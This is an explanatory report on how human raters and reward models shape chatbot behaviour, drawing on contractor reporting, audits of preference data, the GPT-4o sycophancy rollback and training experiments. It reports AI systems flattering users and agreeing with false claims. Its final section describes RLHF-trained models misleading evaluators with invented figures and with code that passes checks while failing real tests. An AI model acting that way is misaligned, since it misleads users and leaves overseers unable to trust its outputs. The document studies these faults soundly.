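### OpenAI's contractors in 2026

Two recent reports by Joseph Cox for the news site 404 Media describe how people rate ChatGPT. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) draws on OpenAI's instruction guides, Slack channels, real prompts and the rating system, and on a conversation with someone who works on the prompts. Cox reports that hundreds of OpenAI contractors on the project read real users' conversations with ChatGPT.

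The contractors read the user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, then rate and criticise a set of possible replies. They don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include where the person lives. OpenAI filters the conversations for personal information but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

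The written guides tell contractors to mark down replies that are too sycophantic or that make ChatGPT sound human. One guide says an excellent response should be "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Such rules may work well against faults that raters notice but like, since a rater who enjoys a compliment can still follow the guide and mark the answer down. The contractors also didn't write the prompts, so the flattery isn't aimed at them.

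The rules can't help with a fault that raters don't notice, and lay raters often missed endorsement in the study by Chi and colleagues. A contractor also has to decide when a reply stops being appropriately warm and becomes sycophantic, usually knowing only the user's side of the story. Summarising the prompt could at least expose some misreadings of what the user wanted, a known problem with InstructGPT's ratings.

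*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) is based on further internal documents and interviews with three contractors on various OpenAI projects. According to one document, a project can involve more than ten thousand contractors. Cox kept the interviewees anonymous because they weren't allowed to speak to the press. Both articles include a request for people who review prompts to get in touch, so some of the sources may have volunteered.

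Two of the three contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One said colleagues used AI "all the time" and that many had been caught. A contractor who admitted using it shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the interviewees worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts forbid using language models and that it immediately removes experts who do. OpenAI declined to comment, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

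If well-paid raters also take shortcuts, low pay can't be the whole explanation. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) cites reported pay above $50 an hour on some assignments, but doesn't link those rates to the fired contractors. The contractor who admitted using AI told Cox they had "just needed a little boost" and felt no joy in the work.

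Some contractors review the work of others for signs of AI use, such as repetitive wording, too many em dashes or very fast work. Their instructions rule out AI detectors as unreliable, and reviewers must instead "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". They must not explain their suspicions to the person under review, since that would make AI use easier to hide. Fast work can also reflect expertise, because a chemist who recognises the gas immediately will finish quickly. Someone who asks a chatbot which answer is better, waits a few minutes and writes a short comment in their own words would show none of these signs.

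A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer to sabotage the models' training. They weren't sure how much difference this made when hundreds of others were also rating. These doubts are reasonable for a large pool. If 1% of raters reversed all their choices, an answer that normally wins 80% of its comparisons would still win 79.4%. One saboteur could do more damage in a project like *WebGPT*, where five people supplied about half of the data, or wherever only one person judges each comparison.

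A rater who tries to sabotage the ratings can also misjudge which answer is worse. If they missed the chlorine gas and thought Answer B was better, they would deliberately choose Answer A, which gives the safe advice.

### When raters ask a chatbot

Cox's reports don't show how common AI use is among raters. The best-known measurements come from writing tasks. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on MTurk to condense summaries of medical research. They estimated from keystroke records and a classifier for AI-written text that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up study, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), estimated that about 30% of workers used one for a summarising task. The share fell by about half when the researchers asked workers not to use AI and made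 it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste.

These figures don't apply directly to preference data. Choosing between two answers takes one click, so a rater gains less by having a chatbot choose than by having it write a page of text. But many projects also require written critiques, and chatbots have become much better and more widely used since 2023.

If raters consult the same chatbot, its mistakes become shared errors. Take the pool from the worked example in which 30% of raters can spot the convincing error in W. W gets 47% of the votes, so training makes it rarer. Now suppose that a fifth of the raters, drawn evenly from the whole pool, let a chatbot decide, and that it chooses W 80% of the time. W's share becomes

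0.80 × 47% + 0.20 × 80% = 54%

Training now favours W, although as many people in the pool as before could have spotted the error. Hiring more raters wouldn't help if a fifth of them did the same thing.

The chatbot could also improve the ratings. If it recognised the error and chose W only 5% of the time, W's share would fall to 39%. Current chatbots can very likely identify the error about bleach and vinegar, and OpenAI's contractors caught fewer planted bugs than its AI critics did. The effect on the ratings therefore depends on which faults the chatbot misses. The effect is likely to be worst when the chatbot is the model in training or a closely related one, since a model that has learned a false statement may both write it in answers and accept it when judging them. The data would then record the chatbot's verdict as that of the human raters, who are supposed to catch such mistakes.

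### Raters without a settled preference

Even a careful, rested rater may have no real preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies findings from opinion research to AI rating. In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave practically unrelated answers. Opinion researchers call such answers non-attitudes. The respondents have no opinion but answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

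Other people form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out, so their judgment can change if the wording changes or something else catches their attention. Unlike people with no opinion, they are judging by something they care about at least a little. Their ratings may also create more serious blind spots. Non-attitudes are often close to random, so they mostly cancel out, but if numbered steps catch nearly everyone's attention, preferences formed on the spot will lean the same way.

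Raters can also hold firm preferences but understand the question differently, as with the different meanings of "helpful" discussed earlier.

Ghafouri and colleagues describe four ways to check whether a rater's answers are consistent:

| Test | What the rater sees | What inconsistency may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Over time | The same item on different occasions | No opinion |
| Framing | The same meaning in different words | A preference made up on the spot |
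| Order | The same answers in a different order | Satisficing |
| Across items | Several items about the same value | No coherent position |

None of these tests can detect whether raters interpret the question differently. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" could pass all of them.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested consistency over time in PRISM, where people scored chatbot answers on a slider. They compared the scores each person gave to very similar items. In 136 of 683 pairs (20%), the scores were at least 15 points apart. Forty-four of those pairs were the identical answers mentioned earlier. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 to non-attitudes, 14 to preferences made up on the spot, four to problems such as careless reading and one to a genuine preference that hadn't settled yet.

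One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because such an answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

The researchers separated the first two categories largely by content. If a greeting got inconsistent scores, they assumed that nobody has real preferences about greetings. Some of the gaps could also have arisen because PRISM's raters saw up to four opening answers together. The same greeting could have looked good next to poor replies and dull next to better ones. Raters might consistently prefer one answer to another even when their slider scores vary.

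For the framing test, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts had the same meaning in different words. A person's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One pair consisted of requests for ways to raise a nuclear reactor's power while overriding its safety systems, and one rater scored the first request 100 and the second 0. With only three pairs, the percentages could be quite different for other topics.

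The inconsistent raters in PluriHarms also tended to rate prompts as less harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median level of inconsistency, and the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters from small groups like those common in RLHF flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

The paper's abstract describes the 13-point difference as the change from removing inconsistent raters, but in the analysis it is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. If both halves gave the same number of scores, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. Inconsistency also may not explain all of the flips in the 18.6% figure, because removing raters at random from a small group would flip some close votes too.

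The link between consistency and strictness could partly be an effect of the scale. A person who scores nearly everything between 90 and 100 will rarely give two scores that are far apart, so they will look very consistent. That doesn't make their scores more accurate, since someone could pass a test of consistency over time by calling every prompt extremely harmful without reading any of them.

Developers can't easily predict who will be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency between raters. The sample was too small to rule out weak effects, but a simple rule such as hiring only graduates would probably not help. Inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, so carelessness doesn't explain all of it. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that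 nobody knows whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

### Screening by agreement

A common way to find careless raters is to check how often they agree with others. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues argue in *Label from Somewhere* (2026) that crowd platforms reward speed and consensus more than reflection. They add that developers usually settle remaining disagreements by majority vote, averaging or an expert's ruling. They also cite earlier work that filtered out people with "strong opinions".

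Low agreement can mean that a rater isn't trying, or that the rater knows something the others don't. Suppose a company tests raters on 100 comparisons. In 70 of them, neither answer has a hidden error, and everyone who makes an effort picks the accepted answer 85% of the time. In the other 30, most raters prefer an answer that contains a convincing error. As in the worked example, raters who can spot the error choose that answer 5% of the time, while the others choose it 65% of the time. The company can compare each rater with the majority, or with an answer key written by a chemist who gets all 30 right and accepts the majority's verdict on the other 70.

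| Rater | Agreement with the majority | Agreement with the chemist |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% |
| Tries, but misses the errors | 79% | 70% |
| Tries, and spots the errors | 61% | 88% |

If the company removes everyone below 65%, both methods catch the person who chooses at random. The comparison with the majority also removes the people who can spot the errors. If they made up 10% of the pool, removing them would raise W's share of the votes from 59% to 65%, and the trained model would give W 90% of the time instead of 73%.

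The damage depends on how many test items contain errors that most raters miss. If only five of the 100 comparisons contained a convincing error, raters who spot such errors would agree with the majority 81% of the time and the others 84%, which is too close for any sensible cutoff to separate them. The risk is greater on specialised projects, where a large share of the items may depend on knowledge that most raters lack.

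Repeating items can help distinguish careless raters from informed dissenters. Someone who chooses at random will pick the same answer twice half the time. A rater who spots the error will reject W both times in about 90% of repeated pairs, whatever the majority thinks. But a rater who always chooses the longer answer would also be perfectly consistent, so consistency doesn't show that a rater is right.

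Asking raters for their reasons gives the company more information. Arzberger and colleagues recruited 30 crowdworkers on Prolific, broadening the mix of gender, ethnicity and ability during recruitment. The participants judged how fair short texts were and explained how their background had affected their view. Many gave detailed explanations or said where they were unsure, and the researchers found that the exercise encouraged slower thinking. Two rounds of rating took 32 minutes on average, including an introduction, and some participants found the exercise emotionally demanding. At that pace, a company could ask for such explanations on only a small sample of its comparisons.

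### Could distress change what raters prefer?

Screening by agreement would also miss a bias that most raters share because of their working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that prolonged strain makes raters favour replies that immediately acknowledge a person's feelings, validate them unconditionally, and wait longer before suggesting a different view or outside help.

The strain could come from other work, if the same people switch between labelling violent material and comparing chatbot answers. It could also come from the comparisons themselves, when users write about abuse or suicide. Rachael Sawyer's job at GlobalLogic mixed the two kinds of work. She told Bansal that she started out mainly reviewing summaries and short films, with occasional violent or sexual material, and later moderated only such material. She described anxiety and panic attacks, which she linked to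 the pressure of finishing dozens of tasks a day. Her account shows that raters can work under this kind of strain, but not that it changed any of her ratings.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their idea as an untested hypothesis. Most of the evidence on psychological strain comes from content moderation, and they know of no direct evidence that such strain has shifted preference data. They make five predictions. People's preference for validating replies should grow with exposure to distressing material. In models, the effect should be strongest in conversations about trauma or loneliness and weakest in neutral ones. Models whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on the distressing topics. Affected models should also validate feelings at greater length before they redirect the user, and should be more likely to offer support than to refuse when someone mentions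 suicidal thoughts.

The four predictions about models are easier to test from outside, but other causes could produce the same results. For example, a guide that tells raters to reward warmth towards people in distress could make a model more comforting on these topics, even if every rater was calm. Testing the prediction about exposure would be more direct, but it requires records of what each rater had seen before each choice, which only the companies could have.

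## Audits of preference data, reward models and live user ratings

Some companies publish raters' choices between AI answers, together with the answers, and researchers can search these records for traits that raters tend to prefer. They can also examine public reward models, which were trained on such choices. Outsiders rarely know who made a choice or what that person had been reading all day. Sycophancy suits this method because much of the evidence is in the text, which shows the user's stated view and whether the answer goes along with it.

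### What wins in a public dataset

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, audited HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features. It judged, for example, which answer was more truthful, which was more concise, and which agreed better with the beliefs the user had stated. Each feature counted as +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 for a tie. A regression then estimated a weight for each feature:

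score gap = weight₁ × feature₁ + weight₂ × feature₂ + … + weight₂₃ × feature₂₃

The Bradley–Terry formula turns this gap into the chance that a rater prefers A. The regression used only these few labels and correctly predicted the rater's choice on 71.3% of the pairs held back for testing. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data and given the full text, was only slightly more accurate, at about 72%.

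Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of winning a comparison, though an authoritative tone was sometimes a stronger one. Truthful answers were also more likely to win. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points when the others stayed equal, but training can amplify an effect of that size. An answer that wins 56% of such comparisons gets a reward 0.24 points higher, and with k at 5, as in the worked example, training would multiply its odds by 3.3.

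However, the feature doesn't separate sycophancy from good service. GPT-4 had to pick the answer that agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". If a user says they are vegetarian and asks for a recipe, the one without meat fits their preferences better, and raters should choose it. A positive weight on the feature could come largely from cases like this.

Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested sycophantic answers directly against correct ones. They collected 266 misconceptions, such as that the sun is yellow when viewed from space, and wrote requests in which a user states one of them and asks for a comment. To make the sycophantic answers as persuasive as possible, they had a model generate 4,096 answers supporting each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

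The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. But the bare corrections were single sentences such as "That seems wrong to me", so the sycophantic answers may have scored higher mostly because they were full paragraphs. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

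Five crowdworkers also judged each pair of a sycophantic answer and a correction with an explanation. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They weren't allowed to look anything up, so many of their mistakes could reflect a lack of knowledge. They weren't the users in the requests, so wanting to hear that they were right can't explain many of the mistakes, although some may have believed the same myths.

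Two forms of sycophancy became less common when the researchers used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers. The selected answers repeated users' mistakes less often and were less likely to agree with users' wrong answers. Both faults were rarer still when the researchers gave the reward model a preface saying that the user wanted the truth. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to adjust its feedback on a text to whether the user liked it. It was already sycophantic before that step began, so earlier training probably contributed too.

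### When the user is right

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked whether agreement with users was appropriate. They sampled conversations from HH-RLHF, Arena and Community Alignment. An AI grader judged whether each user claim was valid, false, contested or impossible to verify, among other categories. It then placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader matched the majority verdict of three researchers on 92% of 299 test items.

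| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference (points) | Difference for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Raters in all three datasets leaned towards the more agreeable answer, but the user was often right. For valid factual claims, the difference was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Arena. The results for unwarranted agreement are weaker. When only one answer agreed with something it should have challenged, raters chose that answer 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Arena and 50% in Community Alignment.

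Raters also penalised answers that wrongly contradicted the user. When exactly one answer did so, they chose it only 41% of the time in HH-RLHF, 26% in Arena and 39% in Community Alignment. This is good judgment, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that rewarding agreement for good reasons can still strengthen a broad link between agreement and reward. If users are mostly right, answers that contradict them will mostly lose, and a reward model may learn to mark down contradiction in general.

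The user's attitude also mattered. In Arena, agreement with valid claims had a 22-point advantage when the user seemed unwilling to hear criticism and a 13-point advantage when the user invited it. When users invited criticism of a false claim, Arena's voters slightly favoured the less agreeable answer.

The differences between the datasets can't show which raters are most prone to sycophancy, because the raters, their instructions and the conversations all differed. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were asked to choose as if they had written the requests. Its conversations are mostly about facts, while Community Alignment has more about morality and how people see themselves. Language doesn't explain Community Alignment's small difference, which was even smaller, at 0.7 points, in the English conversations alone. Three of the auditors had helped to create Community Alignment, the dataset that did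 best. That is no reason to dismiss the result, but an independent audit would be useful.

### Audits of reward models

A reward model doesn't reproduce every choice it is trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a small OpenAssistant reward model, one trained on several datasets and the other on those datasets plus HH-RLHF. The version trained without HH-RLHF gave the higher score to the rater's choice in 57% of the HH-RLHF pairs. The version trained with it did so in 74%, so its scores still went against the rater's choice in 26% of the pairs.

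InstructGPT's raters disagreed with each other about as often, so that figure isn't necessarily a failure. GPT-4 also labelled which answers were helpful and harmless. Its labels agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model agreed with them, but on only 34% of the pairs where neither version did. Some of the contradicted choices were probably careless or unclear, and training may have averaged them out. Or GPT-4 and the reward model may share a bias that the raters didn't have.

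Revel and colleagues also estimated how many points each feature of a text added to its score in each of the two versions, which shows what the raters' choices changed. Harmless text went from losing 0.85 points to gaining 2.09, while the bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The HH-RLHF ratings seem to have weakened an existing bias towards polished writing. That bias may have come from other raters, because the earlier data included human ratings from the *WebGPT* and summarising projects. Tone remained a weakness, as the reward model contradicted the raters more often when the researchers rewrote answers to sound more positive.

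Shapira and colleagues measured how reward models score agreement with a false belief. In some prompts, the user asked a factual question, such as whether muscle can turn into fat, and added a hint like "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenged a previous answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers told a language model to write 64 answers supporting the user and 64 correcting them. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers. All three had been trained on human comparisons, not AI feedback.

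The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer, and similar across the three reward models. The reward models therefore gave corrective answers the higher average score on most prompts, and stronger optimisation should make the model less sycophantic on those prompts.

Shapira and colleagues tested this prediction with best-of-N selection, using answers from a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This confirms that a tilt measured on one model's answers can predict how selection changes another's. The result is weaker evidence about people, because the researchers used the same reward model to measure the tilt and to pick the answers.

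Agreement may also not be the only cause of the tilt. A model told to support the user probably writes in a warmer tone, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or sentiment. Some of the questions also had no false belief to correct. In one, the user asks the chatbot for its favourite colour and suggests blue.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, addressed one alternative explanation, that the reward model can't identify the right answer. They tested five reward models, four of them recent, and kept only the questions on which each model scored the right answer highest without a suggestion from the user. They then added a suggestion to those questions.

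| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Ideally, the figures would be 0% and 100%. The recent models mostly did better than DeBERTa, but even the best one abandoned its first-ranked answer in about a quarter of cases. DeBERTa's figures look more like confusion than sycophancy, since a correct suggestion also made it drop many correct answers. It may have got some of those questions right by luck.

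The three Skywork models are more informative, because their makers trained them in the same way from different base models. They still sided with a wrong suggestion at rates ranging from 24% to 43%, and differences between rater pools can't explain that range. The smallest model had the highest rate, so size may matter, but three models aren't enough to tell.

Reward models also penalise expressions of doubt. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five reward models scored a wrong answer higher without this phrase than with it. When only the correct answer contained the phrase, the models picked that answer about 23% less often on average. Hosking and colleagues had found that crowdworkers marked fewer errors in confident answers, and a reward model could have learned its preference for confidence from raters like them. However, InstructGPT's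 raters may have rewarded hedging.

Correcting a length bias can go too far. DeBERTa favoured long answers to school mathematics questions. Several newer reward models, trained on data chosen to remove that bias, did the opposite, sometimes scoring a shorter wrong answer above a correct answer of almost 500 words. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and hedging biases by finding the direction in each network's internal activity that corresponded to the bias and removing it. This didn't work for agreement with users. Whenever they made a reward model less likely to favour agreement with users who were wrong, it also became less likely to favour agreement with users who were right, or got worse in some other way.

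### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how users' ratings had affected the model. It says that the update to GPT-4o went out on 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, but it was also "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had seen that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version.

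The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably added to the sycophancy because it can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback".

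An added signal can have this effect even if the main one stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer one point below a candid one, and the thumbs score it two points above. (OpenAI hasn't published the real numbers.) The combined gap is then

gap = (1 − w) × (−1) + w × 2

where w is the weight on the thumbs. At a weight of 20%, flattery trails by 0.4 points, and at 40% it leads by 0.2. If the model starts out flattering users 30% of the time and k is 5, training would cut this to about 5% in the first case and raise it to 54% in the second. A developer who kept adjusting the weight might see little harm until it passed one third.

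A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also gives less information than a comparison between answers. The user has usually seen only one answer, and someone who receives bad advice may not realize it was bad for weeks. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence that the answer had no faults.

OpenAI also relied on users when it decided whether to release the update. Its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and people seemed to like the new version in a small user trial. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but their concern was more about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the tests required before release measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results and released the update because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong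 call".

The user trial was a poor check on the training because both depended on what users liked in the moment. If users enjoy a fault, they will reward it in training and approve of it again in the trial. The expert testers instead judged the model by how OpenAI wanted it to behave. They noticed something wrong, even if they didn't name it, but a few people's unease was easy to overrule with a large set of favourable figures. OpenAI has since said it will measure sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good.

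This is probably the clearest public case of live user ratings contributing to a fault in a major product, but it doesn't show how much they contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said each change had looked beneficial on its own. It hasn't published a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Experiments that train models on simulated user feedback can isolate the effect of that feedback.

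Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later ran a similar test on 14 models, placing a paragraph about an invented user directly before that user's message, which made a false or doubtful claim. Unwarranted agreement rose by seven percentage points on average, with a rise of 21 points for GPT-4o Mini and only 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus. The models had no further training between the two conditions, so the added information about the user was enough to change their behaviour.

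### Do people reward agreement with themselves?

The GPT-4o update suggests that people like answers that take their side, at least for a while. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite an experiment on personal advice, published by Myra Cheng and colleagues in *Science* in 2026, in which participants could prefer and trust sycophantic advice. The same research found that AI systems endorse users' actions more often than people do, even when those actions are unsafe or unethical.

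Outside raters may be less impressed by flattery. In the study by Chi and colleagues, lay raters who read other people's conversations found the "friend", who often took the user's side, about as helpful as the "therapist", who did so less. The two studies can't show whether people reward flattery only when they are the ones being flattered, because the answers, questions and participants were different.

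Shapira and colleagues conjecture that author-coupled rating, in which people rate answers to their own prompts, produces more sycophantic reward models, and in turn chatbots, than rating by independent people. They suggest that raters may favour agreement because it is supportive and spares the user embarrassment, whatever the raters believe, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. The conjecture depends mainly on shared belief, because people who write "I think muscle turns into fat" usually believe it.

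An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 20% of people believe a myth. Believers choose the answer that confirms it 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. If independent people rate the answers, the myth gets

0.20 × 80% + 0.80 × 30% = 40%

of the votes, and training makes it rarer. If only the people who asked about the myth rate the answers, nearly all of them are believers. The myth then gets about 80%, and training makes it more common. Nobody has become more vain or less careful. Author-coupled rating has simply replaced a mixed pool with a pool of believers for this one question, and the larger the company's user base, the more reliably this happens.

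Existing audits give the conjecture mixed support. The crowdworkers in the study by Sharma and colleagues sometimes chose sycophantic answers to requests they hadn't written, so the fault doesn't require raters to have written the request. Arena's voters, who write their own requests, favoured agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims far more than raters in the other two datasets, which fits the conjecture. But across all claims, HH-RLHF's raters leaned towards agreement slightly more than Arena's did, and Arena's voters rejected agreement when they had invited criticism of a false claim.

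A better test would have authors and independent raters judge the same pairs of answers under the same instructions. Authors should rate a random selection of their conversations, since people who choose when to vote may do so mostly when delighted or annoyed. The independent raters should say beforehand whether they believe the claim. If those who believe it choose as the authors do, shared belief explains the effect, but if the authors favour agreement even more, being the person addressed probably matters too. To distinguish a preference of 55% from one of 50%, each group would need about 1,600 comparisons, and more if each person rated many of them.

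This would test only the ratings. To test the whole conjecture, researchers would have to train a separate reward model on each group's choices, then use each model to train an otherwise identical chatbot. They should also measure other faults, because a company that replaced authors with strangers might reduce sycophancy but get more answers to the wrong question.

### Tracing a bias back to its raters

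Suppose an audit finds that agreeable answers win 54% of the time. The raters may not care about agreement at all. If they choose the longer answer 60% of the time, whatever it says, and the agreeable answer is the longer one in 70% of pairs, it will win

0.70 × 60% + 0.30 × 40% = 54%

of the comparisons. This is a realistic concern, since *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that sycophancy and length tend to occur together in chatbots' answers. It also cites work in which a model trained to exploit one of these two biases came to show more of the other as well. The regression by Sharma and colleagues guards against this to some extent, because its features include how concise and how thorough an answer is. But GPT-4 assigned all the labels, and if it tends to see warm answers as agreeing with the user, the regression may credit agreement with votes that warmth had won.

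Even a real preference for agreement in a reward model may not come from human raters. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the judgments of Google's Gemma model, which was following Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, yet the reward model rewarded it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues saw one way this can happen. They asked a Claude model to write marking criteria for qualities such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy, and the criteria penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". Many reward models, including Claude 2's, learn from a mixture of human and AI judgments, although Claude 2's helpfulness ratings came from people.

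If the bias does come from people, an audit of anonymous choices still can't identify which ones. As with the votes for W in the worked example, the whole pool may lean slightly towards agreement, or a few raters may favour it strongly. A company could fix the second problem, but not the first, by retraining or replacing those few raters.

Knowing where the raters live only slightly narrows the possible explanations. Among the American raters in Community Alignment, the more agreeable answer had a 10-point advantage when the user's factual claim was false and a 14-point disadvantage when the user held a contested view of themselves. These raters might be easy to mislead about facts but quick to notice self-deception, or the answers to the two kinds of request might have differed in quality. Researchers could use the Community Alignment requests that many people rated to check whether the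 same raters consistently favour agreement when everyone sees the same answers.

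## Training experiments: do models learn what raters miss?

An audit can show which answers raters preferred, but researchers have to train models to find out how different ratings would have changed them. The simplest experiment compares a model's answers before and after training. If people miss more of its errors afterwards, the training has probably made those errors harder to notice. Testing whether it matters who the raters are also requires training copies of the same model on different people's ratings. The best-known experiment compares answers before and after training but doesn't compare raters.

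### Wrong answers that became harder to catch

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to check a model's work from before and after RLHF on two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, the model answered a question about a text of around 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) by choosing between the right option and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the dataset's tests for that problem, 34 on average.

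The experiment used three reward signals, two for reading and one for programming. For reading, one reward model was trained on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind, given without a time limit, and the other on votes on Arena. For programming, the researchers didn't have enough human ratings to train a reward model, so they imitated raters with software. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the software gave full reward to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63), and better than actual correctness did (0.49).

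The people who checked the results are called evaluators here because no model was trained on their verdicts. Thirty-five evaluators from Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to check each answer to a reading question. They could see the text but had far too little time to read it all. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators generally earned more for right verdicts than for wrong ones, and they didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training. The researchers had already dropped candidates who were careless, agreed blindly with the model or seemed to submit a chatbot's work.

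| Setting | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Mistaken verdicts overall, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, reward from verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

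Evaluators approved more answers from the models after the models were trained, but correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. In one setting, 58.5% of the evaluators' verdicts were wrong, which is worse than random guessing.

The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that people accept. Wen and colleagues calculated it only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in the rate can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong. That left roughly 100 questions per setting, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. Laziness can't explain it either, because evaluators used the full three minutes for reading answers both times and spent slightly longer on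 programs from the trained model.

Before training, the reading model sometimes started by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which revealed the error. After training, it argued consistently for its choice and supported it with plausible evidence, some of it invented. In one case, it defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up figures on economic benefits, and the evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree.

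The programs show most clearly how a model can adapt to the way people check its work. An evaluator typically tries a few small inputs and checks the outputs. The starting model's wrong programs usually failed the first such test, but the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, although nobody had used those tests in training. In one pair, the trained model's program passed the evaluator's tests even though it passed only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's program. The trained model's programs also had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so people relied more on testing than on reading the code. They also contained fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

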